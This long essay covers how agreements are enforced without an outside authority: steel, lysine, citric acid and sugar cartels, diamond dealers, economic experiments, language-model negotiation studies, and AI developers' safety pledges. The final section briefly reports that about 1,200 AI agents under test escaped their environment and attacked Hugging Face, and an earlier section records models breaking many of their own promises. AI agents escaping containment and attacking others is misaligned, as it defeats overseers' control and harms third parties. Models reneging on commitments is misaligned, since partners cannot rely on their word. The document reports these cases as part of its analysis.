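In 1926 the steelmakers of Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg formed the International Steel Cartel. Each quarter its executive committee estimated how much steel the members should produce in total, and each national group had a fixed share of that total. Germany had 40.45 per cent, France 31.89, Belgium 12.57, Luxembourg 8.55 and the Saar, then separate from Germany, 6.54.

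*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) quotes a steel cartel's penalty clause. A group that exceeded its quota paid $4 into a common fund for each extra ton, and a group that fell short received $2 from the fund for each missing ton. The groups also paid into the fund every month based on the steel they produced, so the cartel held some of their money before any fine was due.

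Suppose the target for a quarter was 7 million tons, which gave Germany a quota of about 2.83 million. If Germany produced 200,000 tons too many, it owed $800,000, or $4 a ton. If the other groups together fell short by the same amount, they received $400,000, and the rest stayed in the fund. A group already over its quota could therefore still profit from overproducing as long as each additional ton earned more than $4 above what it cost to make.

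The agreement did not set out what would happen if a group refused to pay, and it soon ran into difficulty over German payments. By February 1927 the Germans had submitted their resignations, according to *Continental Steel Trust* (1927), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. They withdrew the resignations when the other members revised the quotas so that Germany would pay less. In return, Germany promised to limit its exports to France. Either the Germans had reached the largest fine they would pay to keep the agreement going, or they had convinced the other members of this.

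Barbezat, in *International Cooperation and Domestic Cartel Control*, found that the Germans paid most of the penalties, though less than newspapers reported at the time. Barbezat traced the payments to growing demand for German exports, whereas earlier writers had blamed strong demand for steel inside Germany. After 1928 Germany had a separate export quota, and its large penalties came from exceeding it.

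The Germans evidently kept overselling despite the fines, but their payments let the cartel continue. The groups had also agreed to limit sales in one another's home markets, which let each national industry raise its prices at home. The Germans would have lost that protection by leaving, which may explain why they kept paying even though the fund could not compel them to.

The Depression made the cartel worth less to its members. German steelmakers had promised domestic manufacturers the world price on steel used in export goods, and this became a heavy burden once world prices fell. French producers took advantage of the Germans' trouble and expanded. The countries coordinated little from 1930 to 1932. Of the nineteen industries whose histories Levenstein and Suslow compared, steel was the only one in which a visible fall in demand reportedly destroyed a cartel.

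In 1933 the original members formed a new cartel that set prices and quotas for each product, but only for exports. British producers joined in 1935 and American producers in 1938. The new agreement avoided some of the old quarrels between firms that exported heavily and firms that sold mostly at home.

### Paying a fine by buying from a rival

Later cartels had to hide their fines from the authorities. Five producers of lysine, an additive that helps pigs and poultry put on muscle, ran a worldwide cartel from the early 1990s until mid-1995. For 1992 they divided 185,000 tons of sales among themselves, from 73,500 tons for Ajinomoto of Japan to 6,000 for Cheil of Korea. Each company telephoned or mailed its sales figures to an Ajinomoto executive, Kanji Mimoto, who compiled a monthly "scorecard". A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

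The five largest producers of citric acid, which goes into food, drinks and detergents, had a similar arrangement over roughly the same years. They reported monthly sales to an executive of the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, and independent Swiss auditors checked the figures. A firm that exceeded its share one year had to buy from the others the next. In November 1991 the members decided that the German firm Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from the American firm Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), and it appears to have done so. Some vitamin cartels also combined sales reports with compensation.

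Buying from a rival works as a fine if the price is above the buyer's own cost of production. A firm that can make a ton for $600 but has to buy one from a rival for $1,000 loses $400, and the rival gains $400 if its costs are the same. Harrington and Skrzypacz could not find out what prices the firms charged each other, so the size of these fines is unknown. The purchases attracted no suspicion, because producers in these markets often bought from one another anyway.

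The alternative was a price war, which punishes every firm, including those that lost sales to the one that cheated. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007, *Collusion under monitoring of sales*) studied firms that can see each other's sales but not prices. In their model, punishments that fall equally on all firms cannot sustain any collusion, but collusion can be sustained if firms that sold too much pay those that sold too little.

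### Why a firm might report its own excess

Lysine producers sold to industrial buyers at privately negotiated prices, so a firm could undercut the others and hide the extra sales. Some firms did. Cheil told the European Commission that it had given the other producers misleading figures, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons, nearly 5 per cent of its 1992 quota, from the cartel's auditors. But the lysine agreement was largely successful. In a cartel of carbonless paper makers, the Commission later checked the figures the firms had exchanged against their real sales and found them accurate.

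Harrington and Skrzypacz's 2011 model shows how honest reporting can serve a firm's own interest. In each period the following happens:

1. Each firm secretly sets its price and learns how much it has sold.
2. All firms report their sales at the same time.
3. Each firm pays a fixed amount for every ton it reported, and the other firms share the payment equally.
4. The cartel continues or breaks down. Breakdown is more likely when the firms' reported sales add up to less.

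A firm with average sales receives as much as it pays, so only firms that sell more than average pay more than they receive. With five firms and a payment of $100 a ton, a firm that takes a ton of sales from a rival pays $100 and also loses the $25 it would have received if the rival had made the sale. This makes undercutting rivals less attractive, and a large enough payment removes the incentive to do it.

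The payments give firms a reason to lie, since each hidden ton saves $100, but the fourth step gives them a reason to be honest. Suppose the cartel's future is worth $50 million today to a firm that could save $1 million by hiding 10,000 tons. If hiding them raises the chance that the cartel breaks down by more than 2 percentage points, the firm expects to lose more than $1 million and does better to report them.

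However, total sales also fall when customers buy less, so the cartel will sometimes break down even though every firm was honest. A fall in sales suggests that some firm may have cheated, but not which one. The scheme therefore works only if demand is fairly steady. In the simplest version of the model, where every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum is equally likely, the maximum must be less than 3 times the minimum with three firms, 2 times with four, and 1.67 times with five. Harrington and Skrzypacz consider this condition realistic for commodities such as lysine, because most large changes in demand are predictable.

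The model explains how cartels like these could work, but there is little direct evidence that members reasoned this way. Harrington and Skrzypacz found few signs that cartels discussed what would happen if a firm did not pay or reported figures that were not believable. They assume members understood that the cartel might then collapse. The model attributes compliance to fear of this breakdown, but in the citric acid cartel the auditors may have been part of the reason.

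### Sugar refiners who held hearings

American sugar refiners tried to prevent cheating without quotas or fines. In December 1927 fourteen firms with nearly all the country's cane-refining capacity set up the Sugar Institute. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) reconstructs the Institute's work from more than 500 pages of notes by Louis Placé, a vice president of one of the refiners. Placé wrote them between January 1929 and mid-1930 for about six colleagues, so they are much franker than the official minutes.

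The refiners agreed to announce their prices publicly and offer every customer the same terms. Since almost any term of sale could conceal a discount, they also banned bulk discounts and long-term contracts and demanded details of every sale of damaged sugar. Some rules made the refiners less efficient. When large buyers in Buffalo offered to pay the higher rail rate for delivery by barge, the Institute refused because it feared barges would make secret discounts easier.

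At weekly meetings, refiners accused one another of cheating and answered the charges. American, the largest refiner, accused Federal of giving a secret discount by loading barges for free, and the two firms argued over whether "free on board" included loading. In another case, an Institute investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale. Placé concluded that it only reflected the seller's bookkeeping, and the Institute told all the refiners about the apparent mistake.

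The refiners uncovered real cheating, including secret discounts and a sale through a dummy company. The guilty firm usually confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, and then stopped. If it kept cheating, the others typically copied that practice. When one refiner charged less for rail shipments, for example, the others cut their rail charges to match and kept to the rest of the agreement. They threatened to abandon all the rules only in parts of the South, where cheating was widespread.

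The theory of repeated dealings relies on much harsher threats, such as permanent breakdown. Genesove and Mullin argue that the refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing innocent firms. Brokers earned a commission on every sale, which gave them a reason to offer secret discounts, and a refiner could not always control what its brokers did. A refiner that retaliated before proving its case also risked being taken for a cheat itself. In late 1929 the refiner Godchaux responded to a rival's violation by withholding its own records, and the other refiners condemned it for acting alone.

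The agreement survived the mild response, and the gap between the price of refined sugar and the cost of the raw sugar in it was 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds wider than in the previous three years. But the higher price attracted outside sellers. Imports of refined sugar, mostly from Cuba, grew from less than half a per cent of American consumption to 6 per cent in the Institute's first year and nearly 15 per cent in 1933. The Institute lasted until 1936, when the US Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal.

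### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow compared studies that covered between 23 and 1,348 cartels each, and found average lifetimes of 3.7 to 10 years, depending on the study. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades. Many economists had once expected cheating to destroy cartels quickly.

Cheating sometimes ended cartels, but more failed because new competitors entered the market or because members could not agree on new terms when conditions changed. A fine does not bind a competitor that never joined, but it can help members handle changing conditions if it lets them settle the difference when one unexpectedly sells more than its share.

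*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) studied recent international cartels and separated those that the authorities broke up from those that ended for other reasons. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand varied were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to end without the authorities intervening. Retaliation may not have been the cause, since a cartel that is already failing has more cheats to punish.

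The same problem affects the evidence on compensation, because firms that trust each other may find it easier to set up a compensation scheme. Zhou examined 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980. In a simple comparison, cartels that combined sales reports with payments lasted no longer than the rest. Zhou then used differences in the firms' languages to separate the effect of the scheme from the firms' reasons for adopting it. The corrected results were consistent with the scheme helping cartels last longer.

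Some evidence also supports the role of patience. The 2011 study found that cartels were more likely to break up when member firms were financially weak, as one would expect if a firm short of cash cares less about future profits. Market interest rates made little difference in that study. But in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, which covers more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, Levenstein and Suslow found more break-ups when real interest rates were high.

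Most of this evidence comes from cartels that were caught. A cartel that collapsed after two meetings may leave no evidence, so the samples may overstate how long cartels last. Cartels that escaped detection are missing too, and they may have lasted longest. Compensation schemes require meetings and shared sales figures, which give prosecutors evidence, so they may be more common among convicted cartels than among cartels in general. Firms under investigation also have reasons to slant their accounts. Cheil, for instance, could hope to look less guilty by saying it had deceived the others.

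Studies of legal cartels avoid the selection bias that comes from looking only at prosecuted cartels, but they have their own, because historians choose cases with good records or interesting histories. Across Levenstein and Suslow's nineteen case-study industries, cartels lasted an average of fourteen years but a median of six. The average is higher because of a few very long-lived cartels, including one in diamonds that went a century before its first breakdown.

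### Diamond dealers and their arbitrators

Diamond dealers can lawfully sue one another, but most choose not to. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had about 2,000 members. Two dealers make a binding contract by shaking hands and saying *mazel u'broche*, a Yiddish phrase that wishes luck and blessing. New members agree in writing to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators. The club fines or expels a member who goes to court instead, unless it has declined to hear the case.

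Dealers prefer arbitration partly because it is private and faster than going to court. Judges may also award too little to cover the loss from a broken deal. The club keeps an award secret as long as the loser pays promptly. A dealer who refuses to pay risks his membership and his reputation, because news of bad conduct travels quickly through the trade. The club belonged to a federation of twenty exchanges around the world, each of which had to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allowed. A member of one could trade at all of them, so a dealer who lost his standing in New York could not simply start again in Antwerp.

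This is close to the community enforcement that Milgrom and colleagues modelled, and a dealer would again pay no more than his future trade is worth to him.

A cartel usually has no threat comparable to expulsion from the diamond exchanges. A diamond dealer outside the exchanges loses suppliers and customers. About 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a club member. A firm expelled from a cartel can sell as much as it likes while the remaining members keep prices high, so it may be better off outside, like the families that stayed out of Barrett's grazing agreement.

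The club also protects dealings with strangers. A dealer from out of town can enter the trading hall only if a member introduces him and accepts full financial responsibility for what he does there, which gives the member good reason to find out whether the visitor pays his debts. The member earns 1 per cent on each of the visitor's deals.

Courts still support this system. The agreement to arbitrate is legally binding, so if a dealer sues another member, a judge will send the dispute back to the arbitrators. American law also lets the winner of an arbitration ask a court to confirm the award, and officers can then collect it like any other judgment. Diamond dealers rarely need a court to collect, but because courts are available, the trade can't tell us how dealers would behave without them.

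### Who watched, judged and collected

| Job | Steel cartel | Lysine and citric acid cartels | Sugar Institute | New York diamond dealers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing conduct | The cartel, from monthly output figures | The firms, from their own reports, with auditors in both cartels | The refiners and the Institute's investigators | The dealers |
| Judging breach | The cartel, by comparing output with quotas | The firms, by comparing sales with quotas | The refiners, at their meetings | The club's arbitrators |
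| Holding a deposit | The common fund, in part | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though members stood surety for visitors |
| Collecting the penalty | Nobody could compel payment | Nobody could compel a purchase | There were no fines, but refiners copied the violation | The club, by threatening a dealer's standing, with courts behind it |

Quotas made violations much easier to judge. Once the steel groups had agreed on the output figures, they could calculate a fine by subtraction and multiplication, whereas the sugar refiners had to argue about what "free on board" meant. But quotas also gave members a reason to falsify their output figures.

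Cartels were most willing to use outsiders for checking and compiling their members' figures. Fides, a Swiss company, collected reports on orders, production and sales from European cartonboard makers and sent back only the combined totals. The Sugar Institute also audited its members and kept each firm's numbers confidential. Firms that did not want rivals to see their books would show them to an accountant who had no power to punish anyone.

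## Experiments with people and with language models

An experimenter can start hundreds of identical agreements, change one feature and count how many hold. Nobody can rerun a historical feud, treaty or cartel without its penalty clause, and the records come mainly from cases where something went wrong.

### Repeated play without a penalty clause

In the standard experiment, two people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, a computer continues the game with a probability that both players know. This probability serves as the discount factor δ. Neither player can fine the other, so the only sanction is to stop cooperating.

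*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) surveys these experiments and reanalyses their data. The 2016 draft pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, including some one-shot games for comparison. About three quarters of the subjects were in experiments that Dal Bó or Fréchette helped run, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

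Early experiments suggested that the chance of continuing made little difference. In 1978 Roth and Murnighan found that 19 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round when the chance was about 0.1, and 36 per cent when it was about 0.9. Their subjects had no practice, whereas later experimenters let people play many repeated games in a row. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted equations to the later data that predict how many people cooperate in the first round of a game. With the payoffs of the two families' truce, the equations give these percentages:

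| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 43 | 43 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 56 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 58 | 63 | 75 |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance that the game will continue, while people who have already played fourteen games respond strongly. The parties to a peace settlement or a treaty rarely get that much practice, so they may behave more like beginners, although they have more time to think and can take advice.

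Theory predicts that the families' truce can hold only if δ is at least 1/2, and each set of payoffs has its own threshold. By the fifteenth game, 17 per cent of subjects cooperated where δ was below the threshold and 53 per cent where it was above. In an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation below the threshold fell to low levels as subjects gained experience. Theory is therefore a better guide to which agreements will fail than to which will succeed.

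Many people defect above the threshold for δ because they are afraid of being cheated, although the threshold does not depend on how much a cheated player loses. In two of the pooled experiments, the chance of continuing was 0.875 and the gain from cheating was fairly small. In one of them, the loss from being cheated was a third of what mutual cooperation was worth, and 86 per cent of subjects cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In the other, the loss was three and a half times what mutual cooperation was worth, and only about a third of subjects cooperated.

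Dal Bó and Fréchette measure the problem by calculating how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating becomes the better choice. They assume that the other player either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects. At δ = 0.5, one of the families would have to be certain that the other meant to keep the truce. The required confidence falls to 50 per cent at δ = 0.6, 20 per cent at 0.75 and 6 per cent at 0.9. In the data, cooperation is common only where the required confidence is low.

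This suggests a use for fines that the theory of two patient parties leaves out. A fine cannot lower the threshold of 1/2, but if the raider pays it to the victim, the victim loses less from a raid and keeping the truce becomes less risky. The benefit is limited, because a neighbour that always raids would not pay fines either. The pooled experiments did not include fines, so they cannot show whether fines help in this way.

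These experiments give some evidence about agreements with a known last period, which in theory should fail from the start. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length. According to the survey, people cooperated significantly more when the end was random. Lugovskyy and colleagues made a similar comparison using a game in which groups contribute to a common fund. They did not find higher contributions under a random ending, but contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when the length was fixed. People who know which round is last therefore often stop cooperating near the end, as theory predicts, but only after cooperating for longer than it predicts.

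### Traders who can leave

The players in these experiments have to stay with the same partner until the game ends, whereas in many real agreements the injured party can find somebody else. Brown, Falk and Fehr studied laboratory markets in which trading partners could form long relationships (*Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, 2004). In some of the markets no third party enforced the contracts, so a worker could accept a wage and then make little effort.

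Without enforcement, most trades began with an offer to a particular person rather than to the whole market. Firms punished low effort by ending the relationship, which had a powerful effect. This punishment is Telser's sanction, in which the injured party leaves and collects nothing. In lasting relationships, the two sides shared the gains generously and the workers worked hard.

The threat may have worked partly because there were more workers than jobs, so a worker who lost a job might not find another. A follow-up experiment, *Competition & Relational Contracts*, tested this by removing the risk of unemployment. Unwritten agreements still emerged, because firms paid good performers more than the average market wage. A worker who shirked could find another job but would lose the extra pay.

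The families' payoffs are fixed, but these firms could increase the loss from a breakdown by paying more than they had to. In the earlier calculation, one family did the same by making regular payments to a neighbour that gained little from peace. A party that chooses to value an agreement more will also pay a larger fine to keep it, but nobody in these markets had to pay a fine.

### Promised payments that the experimenter collects

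In *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Andreoni and Varian (1999) changed the game so that, before choosing a move, each player could offer to pay the other for cooperating.

In the valley, suppose each family promises to pay the other 2.1 for keeping the truce. If both keep it, the payments cancel and each family gets 3. A family that raids a peaceful neighbour takes 5 but owes the neighbour 2.1, and ends up with 2.9. Keeping the truce is also better if the neighbour raids, since the peaceful family then receives 2.1 instead of the 1 it would get by raiding back.

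Neither family gains by promising less than 2. If one did, its neighbour would raid it, and it would end the year with only the 2.1 that the neighbour owed it. If both families reason correctly, they both promise enough and keep the truce, even if they will never meet again.

Andreoni and Varian found encouraging support for this prediction, but also some evidence that people's tastes for cooperation and fairness affected their choices. Bracht later tested the method in a simpler game, where a player's best choice did not depend on guessing what the other would do, and also reported encouraging results.

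Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) point out that no regulator has to set taxes or payments under this method, because the parties design them. But somebody still has to collect what is owed. If both families keep the truce, their debts cancel and no money needs to move. A debt remains only after a raid, when the raider owes 2.1 and holds 5. The experimenter moves the money in the laboratory, but a raider in the valley could refuse to pay, so the promise would deter nobody in a single encounter.

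### Promised payments that nobody collects

In an experiment by Casari and Cason, two people with unequal power could produce a gain if both made a high effort. The stronger one could offer the weaker one a bonus, which was only a promise in one version and an enforceable contract in another.

When the offer was only a promise, the stronger partners most often offered to split the gain equally, but they delivered that amount only about a quarter of the time. The promises still helped pairs coordinate their efforts. Enforceable contracts worked much better than promises, and pairs reached the most efficient outcome more than three times as often as in a baseline.

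Weaker partners usually did not get the full bonus they were promised, so promise-keeping does not explain why the promises worked. They may have worked because an offer signalled that the stronger partner meant to make an effort, or because the weaker partner was too trusting. Kessler and Leider suggest another reason, arguing that the unenforceable parts of a contract, which they call "handshake agreements", establish norms about how the parties should behave. A person who has agreed to work hard may then feel obliged to do so, even though nobody can punish a breach.

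The stronger partner is probably also more likely to pay a bonus than a rule-breaker is to pay a fine. The bonus is owed to somebody who has just done what they agreed, while the fine is owed by somebody who has just broken an agreement, who may be less honest than average and may be angry with the victim. But a breaker who expects many more rounds with the same partner has a selfish reason to pay, and the payable fine depends on this.

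### Deposits in a group

If the parties to an agreement pay deposits in advance, collecting a penalty doesn't depend on whether the party that breaks the agreement is willing to pay. In 2009 Gerber and Wichardt proposed using deposits to fund a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Everyone first decides whether to pay a deposit. If everyone pays, each person who then makes the agreed contribution gets the deposit back. If anyone refuses, the holder returns the deposits and the plan lapses.

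In the example of the ten families that share a pasture, each family loses 0.7 a year by limiting its grazing. A family that has put down a deposit of 0.5 would rather forfeit it than hold back, so the agreement fails. With a deposit of 1, the family loses less by holding back. If the holder detects every breach, any deposit above 0.7 is large enough, and increasing it further has no effect.

Whether the families pay the deposit depends on the membership rule. Each family has good reason to pay if the plan needs all ten. If the plan can go ahead with fewer, Barrett's calculation applies again and only four families join. A deposit of 100 would not attract a fifth family, because a family that stays out never pays it.

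Nine families would again be tempted to drop the rule that everyone must join. A neutral holder could help maintain it by returning all the money unless ten families paid deposits. The holder would then enforce the membership rule as well as the promise to hold back.

Laboratory tests of refundable deposits, such as Cherry and McEvoy's 2013 study of environmental agreements, can examine how people respond to these incentives, but they can't show whether rivals would find someone they all trusted with the money, because the experimenter provides someone to hold it.

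### Language models with contracts they negotiated

Language models can negotiate and act for people, and researchers have begun to test whether the models keep agreements with one another. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play a board game. They tested six models: GPT-4.1, Haiku-4.5, two versions of LLaMA (Maverick and Scout) and two sizes of Qwen-3 (235B and 30B).

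Each player has to cross a four-by-four board. To enter a red or blue square, it must spend a chip of that colour, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and otherwise it scores nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards both players can finish alone, on 20 neither can, and on the other 40 only the player with the red chips can.

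In the version of the game that matters most here, a player can promise to pay for a later move by its partner. When the partner tries to make that move, the player can refuse. Nobody collects anything from a player that breaks its promise. Without any further contract, the models did as follows:

| Model | Promises broken | Games in which both finished | Joint score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
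| Haiku-4.5 | 1% | 82% | 91% |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 95% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 72% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 44% | 66% |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 26% | 52% |

The models broke 32 per cent of their promises on average, with rates ranging from 1 to 94 per cent. Some of the broken promises were not deliberate, because a player sometimes had no chip left to give. Models that kept more promises did not always do better. LLaMA Scout broke more than half of its promises, yet its two copies both finished far more often than the two copies of GPT-4.1, which broke fewer than a quarter.

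Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before they moved. They compared several forms:

- In a programmed trading contract, the players agree which squares each will pay for. Software then transfers the chips when a player reaches those squares. A player that has no chip to hand over immediately gets a score of 0.
- In a plain-language trading contract, the players' conversation is itself the contract. Before each move, another model, Qwen-3-235B, reads the conversation and decides whether the contract covers the move. If it does, the software transfers the chip.
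- In a points contract, the players agree to transfer points to each other if they reach the goal, and the software does so at the end.

The plain-language contract is therefore more than a promise, because a model judges what the players agreed to and software collects what they owe. Only the promises in the table above depend on the player that made them to keep them.

With the programmed trading contract, the joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players finished in 79 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract. With the plain-language contract, which was also enforced, both finished in only 46 per cent.

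The two kinds of trading contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 for each player, but on these boards each player needed two chips from the other, so finishing usually required further trades outside the contract. Players agreed to an average of 1.4 such trades per game under programmed contracts but only 0.7 under plain-language ones. In 94 per cent of the cases where models turned down a trade under a plain-language contract, they wrote in their reasoning that the contract made the trade unnecessary, compared with 74 per cent under programmed contracts. The models seem to have overestimated what their plain-language contracts covered.

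On boards where only one player could finish alone, the programmed trading contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A party that gains nothing from a contract has no reason to keep it unless somebody enforces it. The software enforced these contracts, so the experiment does not show whether the stronger players would have stayed in them voluntarily.

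Each game was a single encounter between two copies of the same model. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each type of contract. A player that broke a promise could lose its partner's help for the few remaining moves, but breaking it had no effect on later games. The results provide little evidence about models that deal with each other repeatedly, or about newer models.

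### Telling a model that a penalty binds it

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose in stories where what is good for one party conflicts with what is good for both. Its 1,535 scenarios cover six types of game, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas. In one of these dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival faces the same choice.

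The study covered fifteen models: Claude 4.5 Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-4o; Gemini 3 Pro and Flash; Grok 4.1 Fast; Llama 3.3 70B and 3.2 3B; Qwen3 30B and 8B; and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model played both sides, answering separately for each. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both answers were to cooperate 47 per cent of the time on average, but the rate was 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus and 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

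Cobben and colleagues then added a few sentences to the scenarios and tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 30B. One addition described a binding contract, signed by both parties, under which the model would face large financial penalties if it failed to take a named action. Others described a message from the other party, a contract that bound only the other party, an offer of payment, or a recommendation from a respected mediator.

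Without any addition, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 62 per cent of scenarios. All five additions raised this figure. The contract that bound only the other party raised it by 3 percentage points, the mediator raised it by 31, and the penalty contract's effect was between the two.

The weak result for the one-sided contract makes sense, because in a prisoner's dilemma a party can still gain by cheating when it knows the other has to cooperate. In Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the one-sided contract raised the crash rate from 6 to 38 per cent. Both models had read that the other driver would swerve, and models that read this often drove straight on. A penalty that binds only one party may therefore encourage the other to take advantage of that party.

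The improvement under the penalty contract is harder to interpret. No model lost anything by ignoring the contract, because the penalty existed only in the story. The result shows at most that a model is more likely to cooperate when told that somebody will collect the penalty. In one version of the text, a reputable institution would enforce it.

The wording also specified which action the model should take, which may account for part of the effect. The mediator's recommendation worked best, although it carried no penalty. The models are sensitive to wording in general. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection about 91 per cent of the time.

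### Who collected the penalty

| Experiment | What a party lost by breaking its word | Who made it pay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemmas | The other player's cooperation | Nobody |
| Brown and colleagues, without enforcement | The relationship | Nobody |
| Andreoni and Varian | The promised payment | The experimenter |
| Casari and Cason, promised bonus | Nothing fixed in advance | Nobody |
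| Casari and Cason, contract | The agreed bonus | The experimenter |
| Wyse and colleagues, promises | At most, the partner's help | Nobody |
| Wyse and colleagues, contracts | Chips, points or the whole score | Software |
| Cobben and colleagues, penalty contract | Nothing, though the story described a penalty | Nobody |

When the experimenter or the software collects the penalty, an experiment can show only what an enforced penalty does. The experiments without a collector are more relevant to agreements that no outsider enforces, but none of them included a fine that someone who broke the agreement could choose to pay or refuse. In these experiments, a computer also reported accurately what each player had done, so nobody had to argue about whether there had been a breach.

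A fairly simple experiment could fill the gap. Two people would play the families' truce, with a 0.9 chance of another round after each one. After a raid, the raider would see the fine on a screen and choose whether to pay it. Each pair would play with a fine of 3, 15 or 40, or with no fine. The largest fine worth paying is 20, so raiders who care only about money should pay 3 or 15 and refuse 40.

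The computer could also turn an occasional peaceful choice into a raid, as the hothead did in the valley. If the theory is right, a fine of 3 or 15 should not make deliberate raids much rarer than the threat of breakdown already does, but it should help more truces survive accidental raids. If a fine of 40 reduced deliberate raids even though nobody paid it, the written promise would have an effect that the calculation leaves out.

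## What AI developers have agreed so far, and what competition law allows

AI developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and none of the main ones sets a payment for breaking it. A company that breaks a promise may lose the trust of customers, employees or officials, but it owes its rivals no money.

President Biden's White House collected the first set of promises from AI developers in July 2023. OpenAI, Google, Meta and four other companies promised to test their systems before release and to share information about risks. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, made similar promises that September. According to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, the promises were voluntary and carried no punishment for companies that broke them.

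### Thresholds that each company sets for itself

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, South Korea, France and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ("Frontier" models are the most capable at any given time.) Each company promised to publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would test for them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below its own threshold.

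That last promise amounts to agreeing to pause if a threshold is crossed, but each company chose its own threshold, ran its own tests and interpreted the results. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several companies had not published one by then, and nobody had the power to penalise them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already had such a framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the third version of the policy, introduced in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

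Anthropic could do this without anyone else's consent, because it had written the policy itself and no rival had given anything in return. The change also makes strategic sense, because a developer that pauses while its rivals carry on may see itself as being like the family that keeps the truce while the other family raids it.

Anthropic made a similar argument in a June 2026 essay on AI systems that design their own successors. It said a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.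 These conditions cover observing conduct and judging breach, but not holding a deposit or collecting a penalty.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 leading developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They did not promise to resist that pressure, so there was no breach for anyone to look for.

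The same month, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the three steps he proposed:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, the kind of continuing access to its systems and training that an employee has.
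2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into software by itself at a certain rate would have to pass agreed tests before its developer went any further. The limits might also cover computing power, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.
3. Undemocratic governments join too, under an international system of inspections.

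Only the first step has become a commitment. Anthropic adopted it without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match it. Neither promise limits how fast the company may develop AI.

The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, report incidents as they happen, and give their own assessment of its models. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. The evaluators would have similar access but less power, because a bank supervisor's agency can fine the bank or restrict its business, while an evaluator from METR can only report what she finds. A company that disliked her reports could end her access, but its rivals would notice and could take her departure as a warning.

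### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk's xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and some reports call it SpaceXAI.

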